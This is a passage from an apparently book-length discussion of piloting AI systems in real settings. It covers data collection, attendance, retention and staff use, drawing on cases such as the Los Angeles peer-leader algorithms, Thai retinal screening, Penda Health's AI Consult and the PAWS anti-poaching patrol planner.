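A silent trial needs data that are already being collected electronically. Hospitals store the X-rays they take, but the drop-in centres in Los Angeles had no record of which clients were friends. When someone has to collect data just for the system, a team can test the collection separately before anyone relies on the system.

### The Facebook plan

The Los Angeles team first tried to collect data on friendships from Facebook. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) describes an app that recorded which participants were Facebook friends with one another. It collected nothing about people outside the study and did not show up on anyone's profile. If it had worked, it would have replaced a week or more of interviews.

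Problems with data collection began at enrolment, because participants needed a Facebook profile and five of the 62 had to create one to join. A new account has few friends on it, so the app could provide little information about those five. Another nine young people, about one in eight of those approached, declined to take part, mainly because they did not want to share Facebook information. The map therefore left out these nine and their friendships.

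The Facebook connections were also unreliable. Wilder and colleagues explain in their trial report that many of the young people who used Facebook were not connected there to the people they spent time with at the centre. Some Facebook friends no longer spoke to each other. To fill the gaps, researchers watched who spent time with whom during the two weeks of recruitment.

In the software that chose the leaders, Yadav and colleagues allowed for friendships missing from the map by giving every pair of youth with no known friendship a 1 per cent chance of being friends. A training session with four leaders covered roughly 200 such pairs, so it should have revealed about two new friendships. Leaders actually gave staff information about 13 uncertain friendships per session on average. If most of those were real, the map was missing far more friendships than the team had assumed, although sociable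 leaders would account for part of the difference.

Wilder and colleagues write that they quickly found the Facebook plan unworkable. Yet all three of the 2016 pilots started from online contacts, and in two of them the message reached about 70 per cent of the surveyed youth who were not leaders. Either a poor map of social ties can still help to choose leaders, or the message spread well for other reasons. Researchers could have checked the Facebook plan on its own in an afternoon by asking twenty clients whom they spent time with at the centre, which of those people they were connected to online, and whether they would let an app see those connections.

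### One random youth, then one friend

Interviewing everybody was too much work for an ordinary centre, so the team designed CHANGE to manage with a few interviews. Staff follow these steps:

1. Pick a young person at random and ask whom they regularly spend time with at the centre.
2. Pick one of the people they name at random, find that person and ask the same question.
3. If none of the named friends is around, start again with another random youth.
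4. Stop after the planned number of interviews and combine the answers into one map.

In the 64-person pilot, staff could do up to 12 interviews, six with randomly chosen youth and six with their friends. The resulting map covers more than 12 people because it includes everyone the interviewees name.

The random picks spread the interviews across separate social circles. The friends tend to be better connected than the people who named them, because a person with many friends is on many people's lists. This pattern is called the friendship paradox. On the nine-person map used earlier to explain simulation, a random pick has a one in nine chance of being Ana, who has three friends. A random friend of a random pick has a one in three chance of being Ana, because her three friends have no other friends. The average person on that map has 1.6 friends, and the average friend reached through a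 random pick has 2.1.

In the feasibility study, the average youth had 3.11 contacts and the average friend had 4.56. Well-connected interviewees can name more people and may also make good peer leaders. But both averages include friendships that researchers and staff noticed. The young people themselves named only 51 friendships, about 1.4 each, so an interviewer would have heard far fewer names than 3.11 suggests. In the 64-person pilot, which mapped only the friendships young people reported, the averages were 2.98 and 4.04. Friends again had more contacts, but participants apparently named about twice as many friends each as in the feasibility study, so a planner should not expect one site's figure to hold at the next.

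### Three lists that hardly agreed

Wilder and colleagues used the 72-person feasibility study to test whether staff could find the friends they needed to interview, and whether the answers were accurate enough to use in choosing leaders.

Staff were reasonably successful at finding friends, locating at least one for at least 80 per cent of the interviewees who named any. The team checked the answers against two other sources.

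| Source | Friendships | Of these, also named by the youth |
|---|---|---|
| The youth themselves | 51 | 51 |
| Researchers watching at the centre | 23 | 2 |
| Centre staff | 46 | 6 |
| All sources combined | 112 | 51 |

The totals also imply that researchers and staff did not agree on a single friendship that the youth had left out.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many friendships were missing from the data. Staff noticed 6 of the 51 friendships that the youth named, or about 12 per cent. If they noticed the same share of all friendships, the 46 they noticed would imply a total of about 390, or nearly 11 per person. That seems high, so perhaps staff and researchers mistook some acquaintances for friends, or the three groups had different ideas of what counts as a friendship. Wilder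 and colleagues assume that every friendship the youth named was real and that some of the others were not.

The gaps had a limited effect in the simulation described earlier. Leaders chosen from the youth's own answers achieved at least 87 per cent of the best spread the team could find on a map with all 61 of the other friendships added. Some of those friendships probably did not exist, so Wilder and colleagues expect the real loss to be smaller.

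This is good evidence that a map can be wrong about many individual friendships and still be used to choose useful leaders. However, the test covered networks of up to 112 friendships, and the loss could be larger if the true number was closer to 390. The test also used answers from all 72 youth, whereas CHANGE interviews fewer than a fifth. In separate simulations on three other maps, leaders chosen after 12 interviews achieved 70, 72 and 88 per cent of the spread possible with the whole map. If the two losses multiplied, the worst case would be about 61 per cent of the best spread. A centre deciding whether the interviews are worth the trouble would also need to know how much spread leaders picked at random achieve, since picking them requires no interviews.

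In the follow-up survey for the 64-person CHANGE pilot, about 80 per cent of the non-leaders had heard the message, compared with about 70 per cent in the HEALER and DOSIM pilots, which had mapped the whole group. This result is somewhat reassuring, but only 34 people answered the survey, and Wilder and colleagues do not claim that CHANGE did better.

### The chain that ruled out ARISEN

Before CHANGE, the team had designed a more sophisticated method called ARISEN. It also starts with a random youth, but staff then have to interview a friend of that person, a friend of the friend, and so on. ARISEN uses each chain of interviews to estimate the size of the social circle it runs through, and picks leaders from the largest circles. The team could prove that it works well on certain kinds of network.

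The proof assumes that somebody completes the interviews. In the feasibility study, staff could find only 53 per cent of the contacts youth named, but ARISEN needs chains of five to ten people. If staff make one attempt at each step and the attempts are independent, the chance of completing a chain of five is 0.53⁵, or about 4 per cent.

| Friends to find in a row | One attempt at each step (53% succeed) | Any named friend will do (80% succeed) |
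|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 80% |
| 2 | 28% | 64% |
| 5 | 4% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% |

The middle column understates ARISEN's chances, because staff who cannot find one friend could look for another. The last column allows for this by using the 80 per cent from the feasibility study, but a chain of five would still fail two times in three. Substitutions would also steer the chain towards people who visit the centre often, which could distort the estimates of each circle's size. CHANGE has a milder form of the same bias, but its users would lose one interview after a failed search instead of breaking a chain.

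In their trial report, Wilder and colleagues conclude that a system can solve a complicated problem internally as long as its dealings with the outside world are "simple and robust", which they call operational simplicity. They distinguish this from using an algorithm that is well established or easy to understand, neither of which was a primary need in their project. Few case workers could follow CHANGE's optimisation, but they only have to hold a dozen interviews and record who comes to each training session. A planner can apply this idea by counting how often the work has to stop until a particular person does a particular thing. If there are ten such stops in a row, the system will probably spend most of its time waiting, however good its algorithm is.

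The young people needed an explanation of the purpose, which made them much more willing to name contacts. Wilder and colleagues give no figures for this effect. Another team could measure it by giving the explanation on alternate days and counting the names. The team should then keep the wording fixed, because changing the script halfway through would change the map of contacts.

### Photographs that the system could not grade

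In Thailand, the data were photographs, and the difficulty was their quality. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early, and the country has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, a process that can take up to ten weeks. Google had a model that could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model.

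The model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and, as a sensible precaution, set it to reject poor ones. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses retook or edited pictures, and *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) points out that this made visits longer for staff who already had too many patients. The system also sent each image over the internet for analysis, and one nurse with a slow connection said they could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

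The share of patients with a failed photograph can be higher than the share of photographs that fail. If one photograph in five fails and each patient has one taken of each eye, between 20 and 36 per cent of patients will have at least one failure, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs fail. A rate of 36 per cent would mean nearly twice as many journeys to another clinic as a rate of 20 per cent.

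Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic referring all those patients automatically. This spared some patients a needless trip and a missed day of work. It also took up specialists' time, which the country was short of, though reviewing a fifth of the photographs is still much less work than reviewing all of them.

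Okolo rightly argues that developers should study feasibility and local working habits before installing anything. But Okolo also notes that Google's researchers had done fieldwork beforehand, so visiting the clinics was evidently not enough. A narrower test would probably have found the problem. Nurses at each clinic could have taken 60 photographs in the usual room at the usual pace and run them through the quality filter. If the true rejection rate were 20 per cent, 60 photographs would be enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, and no patient would have to travel because of the result.

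The model itself did well in a larger study at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy of 94.7 per cent for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. The model detected 91 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. But 31.5 per cent of patients were referred, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. The study also excluded people whose eyes nurses could not photograph. Google has kept using the tool, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that it had screened more than 200,000 patients in several countries.

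### Scans that nobody sent

The Toronto kidney model received images in an unfamiliar format. In Oslo, many brain scans did not reach the software until later. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month study of software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. During the study, 2,167 patients had an urgent head scan at two sites, and 154 had a bleed. The software could analyse a scan only after a radiologist or radiographer had sent it from the hospital's image archive.

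Staff had been told about the study and supported it, but they still failed to send many of the scans on time. Liu and colleagues blame gaps in communication and do not say how many scans were late. One possible reason is that staff had little to gain, since the results came back with a label saying the software was not approved for clinical use. The missing scans were sent later, so the study could still measure accuracy on all the bleeds. The final version of the software detected 90 per cent of them.

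In an emergency department, though, a late result may be worthless. The software took three minutes on average to produce a result, while the radiologist's report took 35 minutes from the time of the scan. The software is therefore about half an hour faster only if someone sends it the scan at once. If staff sent 70 per cent of scans promptly, and bleeds were as common among those as among the rest, the software would flag about 63 per cent of bleeds in time to help, but its measured accuracy would be unchanged.

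Liu and colleagues asked staff to send the scans by hand so that the software would not receive the wrong images or the wrong patients. Another option is to automate that check. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a test of automated eligibility checks at 12 screening sites in London, when the results did not affect care. An automatic rule can also pick the wrong scans, so someone should check a sample of those it sends and those it leaves out.

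### What to measure

Records can be complete and on time but still wrong. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues, 2021) examines records from 74 nurse-midwives who hold village clinics for pregnant women and infants in Rajasthan, India. Suspiciously many blood-pressure readings were exactly 120/80 or 110/70. Some nurse-midwives wrote that they had no equipment to check one baby's heartbeat, yet recorded a heartbeat for other patients. Eight of the 74 seemed to have very few patients, but the state's database showed that these eight had left out a large part of their data.

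Supervisors' opinions were a poor guide to data quality, because some workers the partner charity ranked highly had entered the same blood pressure for everyone. Karunasena and colleagues point out that such workers are often overburdened, badly paid and short of equipment or training. People running a pilot who find records like these should look at the working conditions before blaming the workers.

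A team testing data collection can track four things, and should break each one down by site, shift and member of staff, because a good average can hide a clinic that collects almost nothing:

- Completeness is the share of eligible people for whom the system has usable data. The count of eligible people should come from an independent list, such as the scanner's own log, and should include those who refused.
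- Delay runs from the moment of the scan, photograph or interview to the moment the data are ready to use. It includes any time a file spends waiting for somebody to send it.
- Agreement between sources is the share of entries that a second source confirms. When agreement is low, as it was for the friendships in Los Angeles, the team should test whether the system's decisions change when it uses the other source.
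- Staff hours per record include the time spent looking for people, retaking photographs and chasing missing files. If two social workers need a 40-hour week to map 60 young people, each record takes 1.3 hours and the map takes 80. Twelve interviews at two hours each, allowing for the search for particular friends, would take 24.

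## Counting who attends, who stays and who uses the system

Even with good data, a team may learn little from a pilot if too many invited people don't come, too many participants leave before the follow-up survey, or too many staff ignore the system's output. The team should count these losses separately because they need different remedies. For example, paying bus fares may raise attendance at a training session but won't persuade a doctor to read an alert.

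### Why chosen peer leaders missed the training

In the HEALER pilot, the software chose eight young people for each of three training sessions, although each session had only four places. Rice and colleagues report that staff contacted 16 of these 24 people, 11 took part, and only one declined.

Most of the loss therefore came from failing to reach people. Of the 13 missing leaders, eight never received the invitation, four received it and didn't refuse but still didn't take part, and one refused. Yadav and colleagues say a young person might be in jail or have found a temporary place to stay, and Wilder and colleagues add that some might have no money for the bus. Neither team counts how often each happened. A second phone number or a message left with a case worker might have reached some of the eight who never received the invitation, while a more persuasive invitation might have won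 over the one who refused.

Eleven people attended, which is 46 per cent of the 24 chosen and 69 per cent of the 16 contacted. A centre can use the first rate to decide how many names it needs from the software, and the second to decide how many confirmed guests to expect on the day. The team used an attendance probability of 0.5 in the trial, which is close to the first rate.

### Filling the empty places

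The team tried three remedies. The first was to rerun HEALER without the absent youth. This was fairly easy because HEALER planned only one session at a time, but someone had to be there to run it.

For the DOSIM pilot, the software produced a ranked list of substitutes in advance, so staff could work down it without running anything. To find a substitute for a leader, the software assumed that this leader would stay away and that each of the others would come with some probability. It then searched for the person who would add most to the expected spread of the message. In the popularity pilot, the next most popular person took the empty place.

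CHANGE, the system used in the full trial, accounted for possible absences before choosing anyone. It also replanned after each session, once staff knew who had attended.

All four pilots ended up with ten or eleven trained leaders for about twelve places, so the remedies worked well enough to keep the sessions going, but they could still change who became a leader. A substitute whom staff can find that morning probably visits the centre often, and frequent visitors may know one another. Staff should record both the original choice and the replacement so the team can later simulate how much the substitutions reduced spread.

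Leaders can also stop taking part after the training. In the trial, every leader came to at least one of the seven weekly check-ins, and the most common number attended was five.

### How CHANGE plans for absences

CHANGE uses an adaptive greedy algorithm. It is greedy because it adds one person at a time, always the one who seems to help most at that point, and adaptive because it waits to see who attends one session before choosing people for the next. Wilder and colleagues set it out in their 2018 paper:

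1. Start with an empty invitation list for the next session.
2. For each person not on the list, estimate how much an invitation would raise the expected spread, given who has attended so far. The software does this by simulating many times both who turns up and how the message travels.
3. Add the person with the largest gain, and repeat until the list is full.
4. Invite everyone on the list, record who comes, and go back to the first step.

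Let q be the attendance probability, A the list so far, and ψ the record of earlier invitations and attendance. Let Δ(A | ψ) be the expected number of extra people who will hear the message if the centre invites everyone in A. At each step, the software adds the person v for whom Δ(A ∪ {v} | ψ) − Δ(A | ψ) is largest. Someone who misses the training contributes nothing as a leader but can still hear the message from a friend.

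The nine-person map from the discussion of simulation shows why q matters. Ana has three friends who do not know one another, and Dee, Eli, Cal, Fay and Gus form a chain in that order. Suppose informed people pass the message on with probability 0.8 and the centre can send three invitations. Cal and Ana are the best first two choices whether q is 1 or 0.5, but the best third choice is different for each value.

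| Third person invited | Expected gain if everyone comes | Expected gain if each person comes with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, at the end of the chain | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Eli, next to Cal | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| One of Ana's friends | 0.20 | 0.82 |

If everyone is sure to come, Dee is the best choice, because Cal will probably inform Eli anyway. If half of those invited stay away, Eli is better, because he can do most of Cal's job when Cal is absent. (Fay and Gus have the same values as Eli and Dee.)

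Suppose the centre invites only Cal and Ana to the first session, and only Cal comes. A plan that assumed both had come would invite Dee next, for an expected gain of 0.26. The adaptive algorithm instead invites one of Ana's friends, for a gain of 1.54, because nobody has yet brought the message to that group.

Wilder and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves, on average, at least (e − 1)/(2e − 1), or about 39 per cent, of the spread of the best possible adaptive plan. This is lower than the 63 per cent guarantee that applies when leaders are chosen all at once and are certain to attend. The order of the sessions complicates the problem, because leaders who train early have longer to talk to people. The 39 per cent figure is a worst-case guarantee, and it assumes that the map of friendships and the propagation probability are correct.

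The pilot version of the model also permanently marks each person as present or absent. Someone who missed Tuesday's session because they had run out of money for the bus would count as absent on Thursday too. A centre could reasonably overrule the software and invite that person again.

### How many people to invite

If each invited person comes with probability 0.5, independently of the others, a centre that invites four people will get two on average. The chance that three or more come is (4 + 1)/16, or 31 per cent, and the chance that all four come is 6 per cent.

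Inviting more people fills the places more reliably but can also overfill the room. Los Angeles centres could handle four to six people per session. The last column of the table replaces the assumption that absences are independent with the assumption that half of all days are good ones, when 70 per cent of invited people come, and half are bad ones, when 30 per cent do, so the average is still 50 per cent.

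| People invited | Chance that at least four come | Chance that more than six come | Chance that at least four come, with good and bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| 6 | 34% | 0% | 41% |
| 8 | 64% | 4% | 57% |
| 10 | 83% | 17% | 67% |
| 12 | 93% | 39% | 75% |

If absences are independent, a centre needs to invite twelve leaders for a 90 per cent chance that at least four attend. More than six would then come nearly two times in five, and turning away young people who already distrust institutions could do real harm. Inviting fewer and keeping a few substitutes on call is probably better.

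It is also doubtful that people attend independently of one another. Heavy rain, a police sweep or a free concert would affect many people on the same day, and friends often attend or stay away together. With the good and bad days in the table, twelve invitations give only a 75 per cent chance of four leaders, and a centre would need 18 to get back to 90 per cent. Extra invitations help little on a bad day, so a spare session on another date makes more sense.

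CHANGE has a further problem when friends miss the same session. Eli is a good substitute for Cal because they know each other, but if they are both staying at the same motel across town, neither will come. Three sessions are too few to measure this dependence. A pilot team can at least record the date and reason for each absence, then rerun the simulation assuming that friends tend to miss the same sessions.

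Attendance matters even more when the invited people are the ones who are supposed to benefit. Suppose an after-school programme with an AI tutor raises test scores by ten points for pupils who attend and does nothing for those who stay away. If half the pupils attend, the average gain among all those invited is five points. Halving the effect means the trial needs four times as many pupils, because the required number rises with the inverse square of the effect. Leaving absent pupils out of the comparison with a control group would not solve this, because keen pupils are more likely to attend and might have improved anyway. If attendance is poor in the pilot, the people running it should try to fix that before anyone pays for the larger trial.

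### Who was still there a month later

Retention is the share of enrolled participants who complete a follow-up survey. It varied a good deal among the Los Angeles pilots.

| Study | Enrolled | Completed the one-month survey | When the month began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEALER pilot | 62 | 73% | After the last training |
| DOSIM pilot | 56 | 73% | After the last training |
| Popularity pilot | 55 | 65% | After the last training |
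| CHANGE pilot | 64 | 55% | At the start of the study |
| Four pilots together | 237 | 66% | Mixed |
| Full trial | 713 | 66% | Not stated in the trial report |

The pilots' combined one-month retention almost exactly matched the trial's. Individually, only the popularity pilot came close, and each of the other three could have misled a planner. Suppose a new trial needs 400 completed surveys and will have the same 66 per cent retention. It needs to recruit about 606 people, which is 400 divided by 0.66. A team that had run only the HEALER pilot, where retention was 73 per cent, would recruit about 548 and finish with about 362 surveys. A team that had run only the CHANGE pilot, where retention was 55 per cent, would recruit about 727, some 120 more than it needed.

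The close agreement is partly luck. The pooled estimate, based on 237 people, has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and the surveys were not all timed the same way. Yadav and colleagues surveyed people one month after the trainings ended, while Wilder and colleagues surveyed the CHANGE group one month after the study began. The CHANGE group had less time to drop out but still lost more people, so the timing can't explain its low retention.

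Payment may explain a little of CHANGE's lower follow-up rate. The CHANGE team paid $20 for the follow-up survey and the earlier pilots paid $25, although the paper on CHANGE describes the incentives as the same. Chance is also a reasonable explanation. If the true rate was 66 per cent everywhere, a pilot of this size would have a rate at least as low as CHANGE's about one time in 25, and at least one of four such pilots would have one that low about one time in seven.

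Rice and colleagues report that 48 of the 62 young people in the HEALER pilot (77 per cent) completed the one-month survey, while the later paper gives 73 per cent, or about 45 people. A difference of three people hardly matters here, but a team should define a completed survey before the pilot, including whether a half-finished one counts.

A participant who misses one survey may still answer the next. In Wilder and colleagues' trial, 245 people missed the one-month survey and 300 missed the three-month survey, but only 180 missed both. Because 65 of those missing at one month came back later, it is worth continuing to look for people who miss a survey. Only 348 of the 713 participants, or 49 per cent, answered both follow-up surveys, so a trial whose analysis requires a complete record from each person would have to recruit about twice as many people as it needs.

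Recruiting more people replaces those who leave, but it does not correct for differences between them and those who stay. In the CHANGE pilot, about 80 per cent of surveyed youth who were not leaders said they had heard the message. If 55 per cent of all non-leaders answered the survey, the share of the whole group who had heard it could be anywhere from 44 to 89 per cent, depending on how many of those who did not answer had heard it. In HEALER, 73 per cent were retained and about 70 per cent of those retained were informed, so the range is 51 to 78 per cent. The true figures are probably in the lower part of each range, because people who left the centre had fewer chances to talk to its peer leaders.

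The trial team checked whether participants who missed surveys differed from the rest. It found no statistically significant link between missing a survey and having had sex without a condom at the start of the study. This is useful evidence that the riskiest youth were not the first to drop out, but those who left may still have changed their behaviour less than those who stayed.

### Whether clinicians acted on the advice

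Penda Health, the Kenyan chain of clinics, had trouble getting staff to use its tool before the study that ran it silently for some clinicians. The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to look for errors in a clinician's notes and decisions. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases and judged none of the feedback unsafe, but found that in many cases the clinician had ignored correct and useful advice.

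Penda therefore rebuilt the tool so that clinicians didn't have to ask for it. The new version checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red alert, the clinician can keep the original decision.

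Testing changed several details that affected whether people used the system. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts about missing medical history. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

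At the end of January 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half the clinicians in 15 clinics. For the first month it provided training but did little else to encourage use. It measured use by the share of visits "left in red", where the last check in at least one category still showed a serious concern. At the start, this share was 35 to 40 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts, and about the same among colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. Without the silent comparison, Penda could easily have concluded that clinicians were resolving the problem in over 60 per cent of visits, when the alerts were making hardly any difference.

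The clinics then made several changes:

- Engineers rewrote the code so that answers took under three seconds on average. The tool had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once.
- Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care.
- Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.
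- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and saw how it compared with their colleagues' rates.

The share of visits left in red fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent in the comparison group. In the first month, independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 4 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool than in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. From March to mid-April, the reduction was 13 per cent. Anyone running a pilot that stopped after a month would probably have concluded that the tool did not work.

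The changes came close together, so it is hard to say which helped most. The coaching also did not reach everyone. Among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, the rate improved but worsened again towards the end. According to the study, they may have lost interest in the tool.

The left-in-red rate needs no extra paperwork, but it relies on the software's ratings being correct. The independent doctors only partly agreed with those ratings. They found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the treatment check ended in red and in 34 per cent of those where it ended in green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was unrelated to the colour. A clinician who wanted only to lower their left-in-red rate could also clear an alert by rewording the notes. The independent doctors saw only the notes, so they might not have noticed. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded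 the study and took part in the analysis.

A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the trial included 103 clinicians and offered no additional incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought only 28 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified.

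Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, but their patients did not do significantly better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of these patients, compared with 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven use may have weakened the effect. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It shows that a planner should not assume that a result from a period of intensive coaching will hold in a service that will not pay for coaching.

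### A prompt answer is not always a useful one

*Artificial intelligence predictive analytics in heart failure* (Sideris, Weir and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot phase of LINK-HF2, an American trial of remote monitoring for heart failure. Monitoring data from 27 patients at two sites went to software that notified clinicians of possible trouble. Clinicians responded within 24 hours in 95 per cent of cases, and about 27 per cent of the notifications led to clinical action.

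The 95 per cent shows that staff were not ignoring the system. The 27 per cent is harder to interpret, because deciding to do nothing can be the correct response. Clinicians told the researchers that answering a notification took considerable effort because they had to read the patient's record, contact the patient and consult colleagues. If each answer took 20 minutes, staff would spend about 75 minutes for every notification that led to action, including the time spent on those that did not. A busy clinic might manage this for 27 patients but not for 2,000. Sideris and colleagues used the findings to plan better links with the health record and better patient education for the main trial, partly to reduce this burden.

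People may also use a system for something other than its intended purpose. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, tested a chatbot that collects feedback after a meeting and passes it on anonymously before the next one. In a laboratory study with 28 people, it made speaking times more equal, but ten people at a small consulting firm used it mainly to reflect on their own behaviour. They could not judge how credible an anonymous comment was, and they did not want to upset the hierarchy in their teams. Conversation logs would have shown healthy use in both places, so a pilot team also needs to ask people what they use the system for.

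### When use depends on the site

High use at one site may not mean high use at another. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, evaluated software that suggests which member of staff at a British family-doctor practice should deal with a patient's online request, how urgently, and whether by phone or in person. Staff could accept the suggestion with one click. Engagement was very high at some practices and so low at others that the evaluators struggled to find anything to observe.

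The main reason was how each practice organised its work. The developer had learned most from practices with many online requests, where a team of doctors sorted them centrally. Elsewhere, receptionists or other non-medical staff did the sorting, or few patients used the online form. Some practices closed the form once they had as many requests as they could handle. A pilot at one of the enthusiastic practices would have shown excellent staff use but given no warning about the others. Telephoning a few practices to ask who sorts the requests and how many arrive each day would have been a better guide to where the software would fit.

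Wilson and colleagues also found that preparing a practice for the software changed decisions before the software influenced them. The new system replaced labels such as "24-hour" and "2-week" with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label had a matching new one, so the proportions should have stayed about the same, but they shifted significantly. Anyone simply comparing decisions before and after installation would have attributed that shift to the AI. A practice can avoid this by introducing the new labels a few weeks early and starting its baseline count only once staff are used to them.

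## Technical staff at the site

Developers, data scientists and engineers who work at the site while the system is in use can find out why people stop attending or using it, and can often fix the cause the same day. Counts of attendance and use show where this happens, but often not why. For example, a log might show that radiologists abandon the X-ray software's order every night, and an engineer who stayed late could discover that the night shift opens a different worklist.

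Wilder and colleagues write that it helped to have computer scientists regularly at the drop-in centres during the Los Angeles pilots, to learn about the environment and help coordinate the first attempts to use the algorithm. This is easy to believe, since somebody had to rerun HEALER whenever a chosen peer leader did not come. But the only evidence is one sentence in the trial report. It does not include the number of hours the computer scientists spent there, an example of a fault that they noticed and the social workers missed, or a comparison of pilots with and without them.

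### What developers do there

In the X-ray pilot, an engineer would watch how the radiologists read films. She would also run the software, which in the first days may mean restarting a stalled feed before the morning list. When a radiologist complained that "the list is wrong", she would describe the fault precisely enough for a programmer to reproduce it, then explain the programmer's answer to the radiologist. She might also notice failures that nobody would report because staff had worked around them or thought they were to blame.

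*Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (Wong, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) describes such a failure at a Copenhagen hospital. The model tells an operator whether an ultrasound image of a fetus shows one of the standard views used to estimate its weight. Four medical students scanned volunteer patients with its help, and all four moved the probe around blindly until the model signalled a standard view. Even when they were close to one, they did not know which way to move the probe. A log of the final images could have recorded these scans as successes.

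The students also wanted faster feedback. The small computer the team had chosen to meet the hospital's safety requirements took about 1.2 seconds to process each image, while a laptop with a graphics processor had taken less than half a second. An obstetrician used the system differently, taking screenshots during the scan and checking them against the model's explanations afterwards. There were too few users to tell how common each habit is, but the sessions gave the developers a clear next task, which was to tell beginners where to move the probe.

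Some people stop using a system without telling anyone why. In *FareShare*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they designed over six months with a rideshare drivers' union in Washington State and then ran there for three months. It collects the past earnings of drivers whom a platform has locked out, often through an automated decision, and calculates their lost wages. It could cut the time needed to gather a driver's earnings from 25 minutes to two and a half. But security warnings from the platforms frightened drivers, and the team had trouble with data synchronisation and the consent process. A frightened driver may never finish signing up, and would then be missing from the count of 178 accounts.

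### Patrol routes across water

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, plans foot patrols against poachers. Its first version divided a park into squares and valued each by the number of animals there. The developers assumed that poachers would watch the patrols before choosing where to set their snares, so the software gave each square a probability of being patrolled instead of setting a fixed timetable. They tried it for three days in a Ugandan national park in spring 2014 and for four days in a Malaysian forest that November.

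Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) write in *Deploying PAWS* that the software ignored terrain when planning patrol routes, and that the severity of this limitation was "completely unanticipated". One route in Uganda went straight across a body of water, so the rangers had to walk along the edge. In Malaysia, the software planned a patrol route north over ground so steep that the rangers went north-west instead.

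The first version also chose which squares to cover without checking that anyone could walk between them. For example, if there are four squares and each day's route covers the base camp's square and one other, the three squares without the camp can each be covered only one day in three on average. The software might still call for covering every square on half of all days, since that adds up to the same total of two squares a day.

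*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that the developers then went on patrol at the invitation of the conservation agency, to experience the terrain. They found several signs of people and animals along the ridgelines, which are also easier to walk on than the slopes. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *PAWS* (2017) how they rebuilt the planner around ridges, streams and earlier patrol tracks. On gentle slopes, the new version counts each kilometre of climbing as eight extra kilometres on the flat, and it rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees. It also gives whoever plans the patrols an elevation chart and a difficulty estimate for each route, so that they don't send a team that is good at long, flat walks on a short, steep one.

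On a patrol in August 2015, the rangers mostly followed the route PAWS suggested. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) calls the terrain module key to the success of a field test in Malaysia. The evidence that PAWS found more poaching is weaker. Patrols using it recorded 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. But the earlier patrols had been surveying tigers, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The new patrols covered 130 kilometres, which is only three trips at the reported averages.

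The developers could have found some of these faults without entering a forest. A ranger looking at a printed route could have pointed out the water, and the test in Uganda had revealed the problem with terrain about six months before the team took the same version to Malaysia. It is usually worth showing local staff a week of the system's output at a table first, and saving the visit for what they find hard to explain, such as how tiring a slope is.

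### The work that nurses added to Sepsis Watch

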